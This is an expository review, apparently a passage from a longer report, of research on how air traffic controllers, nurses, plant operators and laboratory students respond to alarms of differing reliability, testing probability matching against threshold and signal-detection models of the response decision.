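The pilots responded at different rates in the two sessions, so the true-alarm rate alone did not set how often they responded, and at most one of the two response rates can have been 75%. Speaking leaves the hands free for the tracking task, so responding by voice may have been easier, and it makes sense to respond to more alarms when responding takes less effort. Among the four experiments, only responses to unchecked alarms in Schuler's two groups with the least reliable alarms came close to strict matching, although Schuler, Dixon and colleagues, and Wickens and Colcombe all found that unreliable alarms made people respond less often or more slowly.

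### Air traffic controllers

Researchers often find it hard to tell which workplace alarms were true, and if they judge by what workers did, they can create a match between response rates and true-alarm rates where none exists. One example is a Federal Aviation Administration study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007). It examined 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close together, and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low. The alerts came from five en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. The researchers compared the time of each alert with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other.

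Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at en route centres and 44% of those at terminal facilities. For the altitude warnings, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of these alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did act on a conflict, 67% of the time they had acted before the alert, because they were watching the same aircraft on radar. Counting every action as a response to the alert would therefore overstate compliance about threefold.

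Controllers at en route centres responded to 38% of conflict alerts, and only about a third of those responses came after the alert, so roughly 13% of all alerts were followed by a response. The same calculation gives about 18% for terminal facilities. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary or a nuisance, which leaves 13% to 19% that were useful. The share of alerts followed by a response therefore appears to be nearly the same as the share that were useful.

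But the researchers had inferred usefulness from how controllers responded. If an alert counts as useful only when a controller acts on it afterwards, the percentage of useful alerts has to equal the percentage acted on, whatever rule the controllers follow. A year later, the same team's *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) classed 62% of en route conflict alerts and 44% of terminal ones as unnecessary, exactly the shares that had received no response at any time. Both estimates of the true-alarm rate depend on the controllers' behaviour, so neither is evidence for or against matching.

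In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks from five facilities to study 497 conflict alerts. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how long the controller took to respond. Of the alerts, 47% were false. If controllers matched their response rate to the rate of true alerts, they would respond to about 40% of true alerts at a facility where 60% of alerts were false, and about 70% where 30% were false.

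Air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert and no slower to respond to it, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". As in the earlier study, controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

This is the clearest field evidence against proportional responding, because it covers both how often and how quickly people responded and does not use their responses to decide which alerts were true. But five facilities provide only five false-alert rates to compare, so a modest effect could go unnoticed. The result also applies to people who are already looking at the evidence. A controller who has seen two aircraft converging doesn't need to trust the alert, so the alert system's record of false alarms may hardly matter.

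We also can't tell from an overall false-alert rate of 47% how controllers behave when almost every alert is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system had produced over 11 months, and judged 313 of them false. A controller who matched would have acted on about two of the 315 alerts, more or less at random, and would very probably have ignored both of the true ones.

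### Nurses and patient monitors

Hospital researchers have mostly measured how quickly staff respond to alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. Clinicians then reviewed the film to decide which alarms were valid (they correctly described the child's condition) and which were also actionable (someone intervened or consulted a colleague, or should have).

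The true-alarm rate depends heavily on whether "true" means valid or actionable. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. On the ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. Nurses who matched would therefore respond to about two in five ward alarms if they counted valid alarms as true, but only one in a hundred if they counted just the actionable ones.

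Bonafide and colleagues timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm that might be critical sounded with no clinician in the room. Nurses received a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", but no clinical details. They generally had to go and look to find out whether an alarm mattered, so the response the researchers timed was this check.

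Nurses took longer when the same child had recently had many nonactionable alarms. A statistical model gave these average times:

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw ward figures, however, the median response was slightly faster in the busiest category (8.3 minutes) than in the quietest (9.8 minutes). The slowdown came from long delays; a quarter of the responses in the busiest category took nearly an hour or more.

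The pattern is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but the researchers counted nonactionable alarms rather than calculating their share of all alarms. On a ward where 99% of alarms are nonactionable, a child with 80 such alarms and a child with 20 may have almost the same true-alarm rate. The first child's nurse hears more alarms and probably has more work. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and they called for a larger study.

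The same researchers carried out a new study at the same hospital between 2014 and 2015, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. The new analysis accounted for several other influences at once, so it should carry more weight than the earlier one. The case for a cry-wolf effect among these nurses is therefore much weaker than the 2015 figures suggest.

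The nurses still distinguished between alarms. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other conditions. They responded in 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if not. In 2015 the researchers had suspected that nurses would respond faster after a real emergency, but they had seen too few emergencies to test this. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes.

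Healio quotes the researchers' view that nurses make "intuitive judgments about the probability" that an alarm is life-threatening. If they are right, nurses respond to the probability for the particular child and type of alarm, rather than to the true-alarm rate of the monitors as a whole. That overall rate was about 0.4%, so nurses who followed it would have ignored nearly every alarm.

These times can't be converted into a response rate. For 95% of the alarms on the ward in 2015, a nurse had reached the room or looked in within about 70 minutes, even in the busiest category. By that measure nurses responded to almost every alarm, but they also visit patients to give medicine or talk to parents, and the cameras could not show why someone had come. To test matching, researchers would need to know which alarms a nurse had decided to ignore.

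*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger set of data, 396,011 monitor alarms from emergency departments at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. For low-severity alarms, the median rose by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour, compared with one second for every 128 for high-severity alarms. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to the most important alarms even when alarms were frequent. But this study is also limited, because it related speed to the number of alarms and not to the share that were true. A small effect of volume does not rule out a larger effect of reliability.

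### Chemical plants

Recent research on process control has had aims other than testing for matching, though control rooms should be a good place to look for it because operators deal with alarms all day and computers log what they do. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. The participants dealt with a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and an overheating reactor that set off a flood of alarms.

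Amazu and colleagues studied which kinds of operator behaviour predict a successful recovery from a fault, and whether filtered alarms, on-screen procedures or an AI assistant help. They measured reaction time from the start of the fault until the operator switched the relevant control from automatic to manual. Operators could check an alarm against the plant displays. But the experimenters did not vary the true-alarm rate, and every scenario contained a real fault, so the results support neither matching nor a cry-wolf effect.

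Working plants may already hold better evidence. According to Amazu and colleagues, plants record operators' manual interventions in audit trails and in databases called historians, but companies rarely analyse them. The records could show how often operators acted after each type of alarm, and how that changed with the alarm's reliability. Researchers would still have to determine which alarms were true without relying on whether the operator responded.

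## Does each operator match, or does the average hide people who respond always or never?

Most of the evidence for matching consists of response rates averaged over a group, and a group can match even if none of its members do. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and ten operators hear 100 alarms each. If three operators respond to every alarm and seven never respond, the group responds to 300 of the 1,000 alarms. Its response rate equals the true-alarm rate of 30%, although no operator's own rate is close to that.

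The same coincidence can occur at every true-alarm rate if all operators follow the threshold rule but have different thresholds because they disagree about the costs. Each operator responds to every alarm when the true-alarm rate is above their threshold and to none when it is below, so the group's average response rate is the share of operators whose thresholds are below the true-alarm rate. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 30% of operators respond when 30% of alarms are true, and 70% respond when 70% are true. A graph of the averages would be the straight line that matching predicts, even though no individual operator is matching.

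To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to look at how much individuals differ. If ten operators all match at 0.30 over 100 alarms each, nearly all of them should respond to between 21 and 39 alarms. If the same average comes from people who respond always or never, three should respond to every alarm and seven to none. An employer would want to know which pattern is present, because seven people who ignore every alarm need a different remedy from ten who each ignore most of them.

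### Fifty-six students who could not check

The first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in their simulated chemical plant suits this question because the students had no evidence except the alarm. The researchers randomly assigned 56 students to true-alarm rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with 10 to 12 students at each. Containers of the finished product passed a control station about six times a minute. When a red light signalled a bad container, the student had five seconds to click a "rework" button or let the container pass. Meanwhile, the student mentally calculated how much of various chemicals to order.

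Students gained or lost two points for each decision about a container and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. The points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top of a base payment of €7. Since the response threshold was 0.50, students would have earned the most by ignoring every alarm at true-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and responding to every alarm at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, no policy was better than any other.

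After the 100 practice trials, the students saw a table of how many true alarms, false alarms and misses the system had produced, so they had little left to learn about it by the time their decisions counted. Two blocks of 100 containers followed, in random order and without feedback. Manzey and colleagues expected most students at the three middle rates to match.

The averages from the second block seemed to bear this out at true-alarm rates up to 0.5, where they suggested "an almost ideal probability matching strategy". Above that, they jumped to nearly 100%. The individual results were much less tidy:

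| True-alarm rate | Students | Responded to nearly all | Mixed | Ignored nearly all | Average rate of mixed responders | Estimated group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 47% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 66% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 84% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 100% |

"Nearly all" means at least 90%. In the first three rows, the split between mixed responders and ignorers is inferred from the number of people in each statistical test. In the fourth, the researchers describe five mixed responders but include only four in their test. In the last column, "nearly all" counts as 100% and "nearly none" as 0%.

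Across the five groups, 35 of the 56 students responded to nearly every alarm or almost none. Of the 35 students in the three groups with true-alarm rates of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly every alarm. In the group with a true-alarm rate of 0.3, the average looks like perfect matching only because it combines five students who responded to about half the alarms, five who ignored them and one who responded to them all.

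The total of 35 is slightly biased against matching, however. A student who matched at a true-alarm rate of 0.1 would ignore about 90% of alarms, which is also the cutoff for all-or-none responding. With about 42 alarms in the block, about three in five true matchers would be classed as all-or-none by chance. The same problem arises at 0.9. Only the three middle groups give a clean comparison, and their 34 students divided about equally between mixed and all-or-none responding.

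The group at 0.1 still provides some evidence, because it responded to only about 16% of alarms on average. The four mixed responders and the one student who answered nearly every alarm account for almost all of those responses. The other seven must have averaged no more than about 4%, well below the 10% that matching predicts.

### How close did the mixed responders come?

Half the students at the middle rates mixed their responses, but Manzey and colleagues found that the mixed responders responded too often to be matching. Their response rate exceeded the true-alarm rate by 16 percentage points when the true-alarm rate was 0.5 and by 14 points when it was 0.7, both statistically significant differences. At 0.1 the excess was 10 points, which narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

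The difference was significant at every true-alarm rate except 0.3, and that exception is weak support for matching. Five people were tested at 0.3, and their average response rate was 17 points above the true-alarm rate, the largest excess of the four. This excess was not significant because the five differed so much from one another. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 24 points and a 95% confidence interval for the average of 17% to 77%. If all five had the same tendency to respond, the standard deviation would have been only about 7 points, given the 47 or so alarms in the block. So at least some of the five were not matching.

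Mixing responses also lowered a student's expected score. At a true-alarm rate of 0.3, a student who ignored every alarm could expect to gain about 37 points from the alarms in a block, whereas one who responded to 47% of them at random could expect about two. The second student would have needed another 23 correct chemical orders to make up the difference. Students in the three lower groups averaged about 75 a block.

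According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss and his co-authors reported a similar tendency to over-respond in 1995. The students whose responses gave the original 90% figure therefore seem to have answered more alarms than strict matching predicts. Group averages can easily hide this, because people who ignore every alarm lower the average towards the true-alarm rate.

Each student in the chemical plant dealt with only one true-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether the response rate of a student who responded to only some alarms would rise and fall with the true-alarm rate.

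A later experiment in the same simulated plant also found that mixing was common at middling rates of true alarms. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared several alarm designs, again without letting students check the alarms. When 43% of alarms were true, most students mixed. When 69% were true, every student responded to nearly every alarm. Another design gave separate warnings of different reliability, and 10 of 14 students ignored nearly all of the least reliable ones, which were true 18% of the time.

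Zirk and colleagues classed every response rate between 10% and 90% as probability matching. By that definition, a student who responds to 85% of alarms when 43% are true is a matcher. Their results are good evidence that individuals respond to some alarms and ignore others when 43% are true, but much weaker evidence about whether those individuals' response rates are close to 43%.

### Moving to an extreme with practice

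Students in the chemical-plant experiment knew the true-alarm rate before the main trials began. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (2023), Schuler and Yang followed 41 students who had to discover it themselves. They used the drone task described earlier, in which students could check the surveillance images. The aid gave 30 alarms over 100 trials, and 21 of them were true, a rate of 0.70.

Blind compliance (acting on an alarm without checking) became more common as the session went on:

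| Trials | Average blind compliance | Standard deviation (points) | Blindly complied with nearly all | Blindly complied with nearly none | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 36 | 4 | 19 | 18 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 41 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 44 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 46 | 16 | 15 | 10 |

(In their text, Schuler and Yang give 15 and 16 for the last quarter, the reverse of their table. Either way, 31 of the 41 students had reached an extreme.)

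The group average rose towards the true-alarm rate of 70% while the number of students between the two extremes fell from 18 to 10. Schuler and Yang remark that the group appeared to be matching although most individuals were not. The spread of the results supports this. The standard deviation had reached 46 points by the last quarter. With an average of 54%, it would be about 50 points, its approximate maximum, if every student complied either always or never, and about 18 points if all 41 had the same tendency to comply and differed only by chance.

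However, the 15 or so students who blindly complied with almost no alarms may have checked them all or given up on the aid, and the counts are consistent with either.

Schuler's dissertation experiment, with the same task and 125 students, does separate them. In the last 25 trials, the students divided as follows:

| True-alarm rate | Blindly complied with nearly all | Checked nearly all | Ignored nearly all without checking | None of these |
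|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.46 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.57 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | 45 | 9 | 51 |

Far more students checked nearly all alarms than ignored nearly all, so many of those at the bottom of the scale in the smaller study were probably checking too. Practice again made all-or-none responding more common. In the first 25 trials, nine students complied blindly with nearly all alarms and none ignored nearly all. By the end, 29 students did one or the other. Their choices also made sense given the true-alarm rate, as nobody ignored nearly all alarms at rates of 0.46 or above, and nobody complied blindly with nearly all at 0.18.

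The 51 students in the last column would include anyone who checked half the alarms and accepted the rest, or who checked 80% and ignored the rest. Neither would be matching, because a student who matched would have to accept some unchecked alarms and reject others in the right proportion. The counts do not show how many did.

Students who ignored or accepted nearly every alarm help to explain the two cases in which this experiment seemed to support strict matching. At a true-alarm rate of 0.18, students as a group accepted about 14% of the alarms they left unchecked. But the six students who ignored nearly everything accounted for more than half of those unchecked alarms. Without them, the acceptance rate would be between a fifth and a third. At 0.33, the group accepted about 39% of unchecked alarms. Leaving out the three students who ignored nearly all and the one who accepted nearly all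 raises that to a little under half. In both groups, the remaining students seem to have accepted more alarms than strict matching predicts, as the mixed responders in the chemical plant did.

In the dissertation, Schuler also reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues in which 60 students each worked with two aids, one with a true-alarm rate of 0.54 and one with 0.78. The researchers had told the students something about how reliable the aids were, and the students could check the images. In the second half of the session with each aid, six students complied blindly with nearly all alarms from the poorer aid, and 15 did so with the better one. Twenty-nine students checked nearly all alarms from the poorer aid, and 19 did so with the better one. So at least nine students complied blindly with nearly all alarms from the better aid but not from the poorer one. This is what we would expect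 if they had a threshold, although they could have reached the extreme in small steps.

### What the 90% cut can get wrong

These counts all depend on the cutoff for all-or-none responding, and the 90% cutoff is arbitrary. In the chemical plant, the mixed responders at a true-alarm rate of 0.7 responded on average to 52 of about 62 alarms (84%). Four more responses each would have made them all-or-none. Manzey and colleagues say that most of these students responded to more than 80% of alarms, so a cutoff of 80% would have raised the all-or-none total from 35 to at least 38. It seems more natural to describe someone who responds to 84% of alarms as a person who nearly always responds than as a matcher who is 14 percentage points above the true-alarm rate.

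Short blocks make the classification cruder. Schuler and Yang split 30 alarms into four quarters, so each student had only seven or eight alarms per quarter. Seven out of eight is less than 90%, so a single exception took a student out of the top category. But a student inclined to comply with 80% of alarms would comply with all seven in a quarter about one time in five, and would then look all-or-none. Schuler acknowledges that too few trials can make behaviour look more extreme than it is.

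Chance cannot account for most of the students who complied with every alarm, though. Someone who responded at random, with a 70% chance of complying with each alarm, would comply with every alarm in a quarter only 6% to 8% of the time. If all 41 students had done this, two or three should have complied with every alarm in the last quarter, but about 16 did.

Longer blocks reduce the effect of chance but can hide a change of mind, like that of the imaginary student who responded to the first 15 of 60 alarms and ignored the rest. Counting the switches between responding and ignoring would reveal the change. That student switched once, while a person who responded to 15 of the 60 at random would usually switch more than 20 times.

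Students who are still learning about an alarm are the most likely to switch in this way, and the rise in blind compliance from quarter to quarter suggests that some did. Switching explains the mixing in the chemical plant study less convincingly, because those students had already practised and seen the true figures, and the researchers classified them using only the second block. But some may still have been changing their minds, since average response rates became more extreme from the first block to the second.

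### What remains of the 90% figure

Bliss later found far more all-or-none responding than the original 10% when he reviewed a set of his own studies in *An Investigation of Extreme Alarm Response Patterns in Laboratory Experiments* (2003). According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the review, up to 52% of participants responded to all alarms or none in studies that did not let them check alarms, compared with 0% to 12% in studies that did.

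The 52% is the top of a range, not an average. The comparison may also reflect more than the chance to check. Schuler and Yang describe the groups without validity information as having been told how reliable the alarms were overall, and people who know the odds from the start may settle on a policy sooner. The true-alarm rates in the review ranged only from 0.50 to 0.75. At the upper end of that range, responding to every alarm is the best policy if missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, so all-or-none responding should be fairly easy to find there. Mostly false alarms are more common in practice, and the chemical plant results are a better guide to those.

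Among people who could check the alarms, the low share who responded to all or none of them is not evidence of matching either, because people who check every alarm also respond to some and not others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 10% of participants responded to all or none, which is within the range Bliss later found for people who could check.

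The claim that about 90% of people match is therefore not accurate as a general description of individuals. A better estimate is that about half mix and half respond all-or-none when they cannot check the alarms and the true-alarm rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. This estimate rests mainly on 34 students in one laboratory, so the true share of mixers could easily be a third or two-thirds. The share probably also varies across that range of true-alarm rates, since Zirk and colleagues found no mixers at 0.69.

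Some people nevertheless persist in mixed responding even when it costs them money. At a true-alarm rate of 0.3, every response to an alarm lowered the students' expected earnings, yet five of the 11 still responded to some alarms and ignored others after 200 trials and a full explanation of the odds. On average, these five responded to nearly half of the alarms, whereas matchers would have responded to about 30%.

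## When is responding to only some alarms the right policy?

Many operators know more about each alarm than those students in the chemical plant did. A controller can look at the radar, and a nurse knows which patient has been unstable all morning. When operators have this kind of evidence, the best share of alarms to respond to is often close to the true-alarm rate.

### Comparing responses to true and false alarms

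A perfect operator and a matcher both respond at the true-alarm rate (PPV), but the perfect operator's response rate for true alarms (r_T) is higher than the rate for false ones (r_F). The overall response rate is a weighted average of the two:

response rate = PPV × r_T + (1 − PPV) × r_F

Equal rates are not enough to prove matching, because someone who responds to every alarm also has equal rates, both 100%. A matcher's two rates must also equal the true-alarm rate.

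Operators who respond to true alarms more often than false ones may still be probability matching on some alarms. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, and an operator checks half of all alarms, responds to the true ones among them, and matches on the rest by responding to 25% of them. This operator responds to 62.5% of true alarms and 12.5% of false ones, or 25% of all alarms. To detect the matching, a researcher would have to record which alarms the operator checked.

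The comparison also needs many true alarms, which are scarce when most alarms are false. In the simulated chemical plant, a block of 100 containers at a true-alarm rate of 0.1 had about four true alarms. A student who responded to a random 10% of alarms would miss all four about two-thirds of the time, so a single block gives a poor estimate of r_T.

The students in Dixon and colleagues' study, who could read a gauge, showed a wide gap between the two rates. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result by Bustamante, who found that when 18% of alarms were true, people distinguished true alarms from false ones better if they had validity information.

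### The contingent criterion model

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, described operators in cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms as alerted monitors, people who work alongside an automatic system that monitors the process. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model of how these operators decide. In the model, operators have their own evidence, such as a gauge reading, that tends to be higher when there is a problem, and they act if it is above their criterion. They use a lower criterion after an alarm than during silence, because an alarm makes a problem more probable, so weaker evidence is enough to justify acting.

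The usual measure of the criterion is β, a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of getting a reading exactly at the criterion if there is a problem, divided by the probability of getting the same reading if there is none. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best setting after an alarm, which in the notation used earlier is

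β = (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If both mistakes are equally bad, this reduces to β = (1 − PPV) / PPV. At a true-alarm rate of 0.25, β is 3, so the operator should respond to each alarm only if their evidence about it is at least three times as likely with a real problem as without one. Evidence three times as likely raises the probability of a real problem from one in four to one in two, which is the threshold for responding in this case.

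To get response rates from β, the model assumes that the operator's readings follow two normal curves of equal width, one for true alarms and one for false, whose averages are d' apart. Measured from the midpoint between the averages, the criterion is c = ln β / d'. The response rates are then

r_T = Φ(d'/2 − c) and r_F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

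If an operator's own d' is 2, costs are equal and the true-alarm rate is 0.25, then c is (ln 3)/2 = 0.55. The operator responds to Φ(0.45) = 67% of true alarms and Φ(−1.55) = 6% of false ones, which amounts to 21% of all alarms. They make the right decision 87% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores every alarm and 62.5% for someone who probability-matches with no evidence.

The same calculation gives the best response rates for operators with better or worse evidence:

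| Operator's own d' | Best response rate when 25% of alarms are true | When 50% are true | When 75% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Perfect evidence | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Operators with good evidence should respond at close to the true-alarm rate, and operators with very poor evidence should respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none, except when the true-alarm rate is at the threshold. An experimenter who saw only the response rates in the third row would probably conclude that the operator was matching.

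### Criteria that move too little

People shift their criterion in the right direction when an alarm sounds, but usually not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar review several decades of experiments, including studies of factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection, in which people adjusted too little to the odds and the payoffs, a pattern researchers call "sluggish beta". In two experiments on a simulated production task, people gave useful warnings too little weight but kept responding to warnings unrelated to the system's state.

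An operator with weak evidence can look like a matcher if they adjust their response criterion too little. With a d' of 1, the best response rates are 11%, 50% and 89% at true-alarm rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the operator moves ln β only half as far from zero as they should, the rates become 23%, 50% and 77%, which are within two points of perfect matching. At a true-alarm rate of 0.25, this operator responds to 48% of true alarms (r_T) and 15% of false ones (r_F), so comparing r_T with r_F would still show that they can partly tell true alarms from false ones, which the overall rate does not show.

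Even an operator who ignores the true-alarm rate will respond to more alarms when more of them are true. With a d' of 2 and a criterion fixed at the midpoint, the operator responds to 84% of true alarms (r_T) and 16% of false alarms (r_F), whatever the true-alarm rate. The overall response rate is then 33%, 50% or 67% when the true-alarm rate is 25%, 50% or 75%. A response rate that rises with the true-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that operators take that rate into account, unless they had no other evidence about whether each alarm was true.

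The right response rate also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a problem is nine times as bad as responding to a false alarm, an operator with a d' of 2 and a true-alarm rate of 0.25 should respond to about 48% of alarms. That is nearly twice the true-alarm rate, and a researcher who assumed the two errors were equally bad would call it over-responding.

Researchers can also use the equations to estimate d' and β from response rates. If Dixon and colleagues' group of students is treated as one person, response rates of 93% for true alarms and 35% for false ones imply a d' of about 1.9 and a β of about 0.36. With their true-alarm rate of 0.56, the best β would have been 0.80 if missing a fault and making a false report were equally bad. The students responded too readily by that standard, but their criterion would have been about right if a miss were a little over twice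 as bad as a false report.

That calculation assumes the model is correct. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, warn that a shift in the criterion doesn't prove that anyone is using two criteria, because any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an alarm will produce such a shift. The operator described earlier, who checks half the alarms and guesses about the rest, would show the shift without ever comparing a reading with a criterion.

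The model also assumes that the operator's evidence and the alarm's are independent once we know whether there is a problem, but often they are not. If a controller and a conflict alert both use the same radar track, an error in the track can make both wrong. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, varied how much the person's information overlapped with the alarm's, and found that the two together detected problems less well as the overlap increased. An operator who treats a shared error as independent confirmation will be too confident that the alarm is true.

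### Evidence too weak to change the decision

Operators who have some evidence about which alarms are false should still respond to every alarm if that evidence never brings the probability of a real problem below the response threshold. Suppose half of all alarms are true and missing a problem is nine times as bad as a false response, so the threshold is 10%. The operator has hunches about which alarms are false, and the hunches are right 80% of the time for true and false alarms alike. When the operator suspects a false alarm, the probability of a real problem falls from 50% to 20%. That is still twice the threshold, so they should respond. If only a quarter of alarms were true, the same hunch would lower the probability to 8%, and they should ignore the alarm.

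*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a case of the first kind. An alert indicates that a milk container is empty, and a control room operator must decide whether to start cleaning it. With the costs and probabilities in the example, the operator should start cleaning after every alert, even one they suspect is false. The operator then adds nothing to the decision, since anyone who knew what the alert indicated could predict the operator's action.

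When missing a problem would be much worse than responding to a false alarm, and operators have no information about whether an alarm is valid, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding instruction to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots usually have such an instruction for their collision-avoidance system.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated that an operator's own evidence may add little even when they use it perfectly. If the operator and the alarm each have a d' of 1, their best combined d' is about 1.3. If the alarm has a d' of 2 and the operator has a d' of 1, the best is about 2.06, barely better than the alarm alone. This second operator gains almost nothing by responding to only some alarms, and can easily do worse than the alarm by trusting their own judgement too much.

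### What is a check worth?

So far the operator's evidence has been free. In practice, people often have to stop what they are doing to get it. Schuler sets out the best policy for this situation, crediting it to Yang (2024). Let k be the cost of checking one alarm, and assume that a check always reveals the truth. For each alarm, the operator can

- ignore it, at an expected cost of PPV × C_miss
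- respond without checking, at an expected cost of (1 − PPV) × C_FA
- check it and then do the right thing, at a cost of k.

Checking is the cheapest of these when

k / C_miss < PPV < 1 − k / C_FA

Below this range, the operator should ignore every alarm, and above it, they should respond to every alarm without checking. If k is so high that the lower limit exceeds the upper one, checking is never worthwhile and the ordinary response threshold applies.

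In Schuler's example, ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one are equally bad, and checking an alarm is a quarter as bad as either mistake. The operator should then check every alarm when the true-alarm rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. Because checking leads them to respond to exactly the true alarms, their response rate in this range would equal the true-alarm rate, as matching predicts. They would respond to no alarms below 0.25 and to every alarm above 0.75.

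In the earlier example of 100 alarms, a missed problem costs 9 and a false response costs 1. If a check costs 0.5, checking every alarm has the lowest expected cost when the true-alarm rate is between about 0.06 and 0.50. At a rate of 0.25, checking all 100 alarms costs 50, while responding to all of them without checking costs 75.

The policy depends on strong assumptions: the operator must know the true-alarm rate, every check must take the same time and effort, and the delay must do no harm. Manzey and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, looking at the underlying data often leaves some doubt. The alarms must also look alike before the operator checks them. An operator who already has a rough idea of which alarms are true should apply the range to each alarm's own probability, checking the doubtful ones and deciding on the rest without a check.

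### Students who checked alarms that were 90% false

Manzey and colleagues' three later experiments used the same chemical plant and the same five true-alarm rates as their first, but students could now verify any alarm. In the second experiment, the 80 students did this by clicking a button, choosing the container from a list and waiting two seconds for a heat image, which was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds in all, during which they could not order chemicals.

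Students checked nearly all alarms even when 90% were false. The researchers had expected them to check most at a true-alarm rate of 0.5, where they were least certain, and least at 0.1 and 0.9. Among the 32 students with true-alarm rates of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90% of them. At 0.9, students most often complied without checking, although only five of the 16 did so for nearly every alarm.

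In the third experiment, checking was harder because the 60 students had to verify the pressure as well as the temperature, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern across the true-alarm rates stayed the same. Only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third task, which was to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds. The added task changed their responses at both ends of the scale. The table shows what students most often did when an alarm sounded.

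| True-alarm rate | Experiment 2: eight-second check | Experiment 3: 14-second check | Experiment 4: third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Checked | Checked | Ignored |
| 0.3 | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 0.5 | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 0.7 | Checked | Checked | Responded without checking |
| 0.9 | Responded without checking | Responded without checking | Responded without checking |

In the fourth experiment, three of the 12 students at 0.1 ignored more than 90% of alarms. The cry-wolf effect had returned, even though these students could still check. Checking now delayed two other tasks that earned points, which raised k. A higher k narrows, from both ends, the range in which checking is worthwhile, and the results roughly matched this prediction.

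Whether the students in the second experiment checked too much depends on how many points they lost by checking. A wrong decision left them four points worse off than a right one. In the first experiment, students with true-alarm rates of 0.5 or less completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, or one about every 10 seconds, and each order earned 1.5 points. Eight seconds of ordering was therefore worth about 1.2 points, which would make checking worthwhile at true-alarm rates between 0.29 and 0.71. The actual loss was smaller. Students who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per block, worth 21 points, or a little under half a point per alarm. At that loss, checking was worthwhile at rates between about 0.11 and 0.89.

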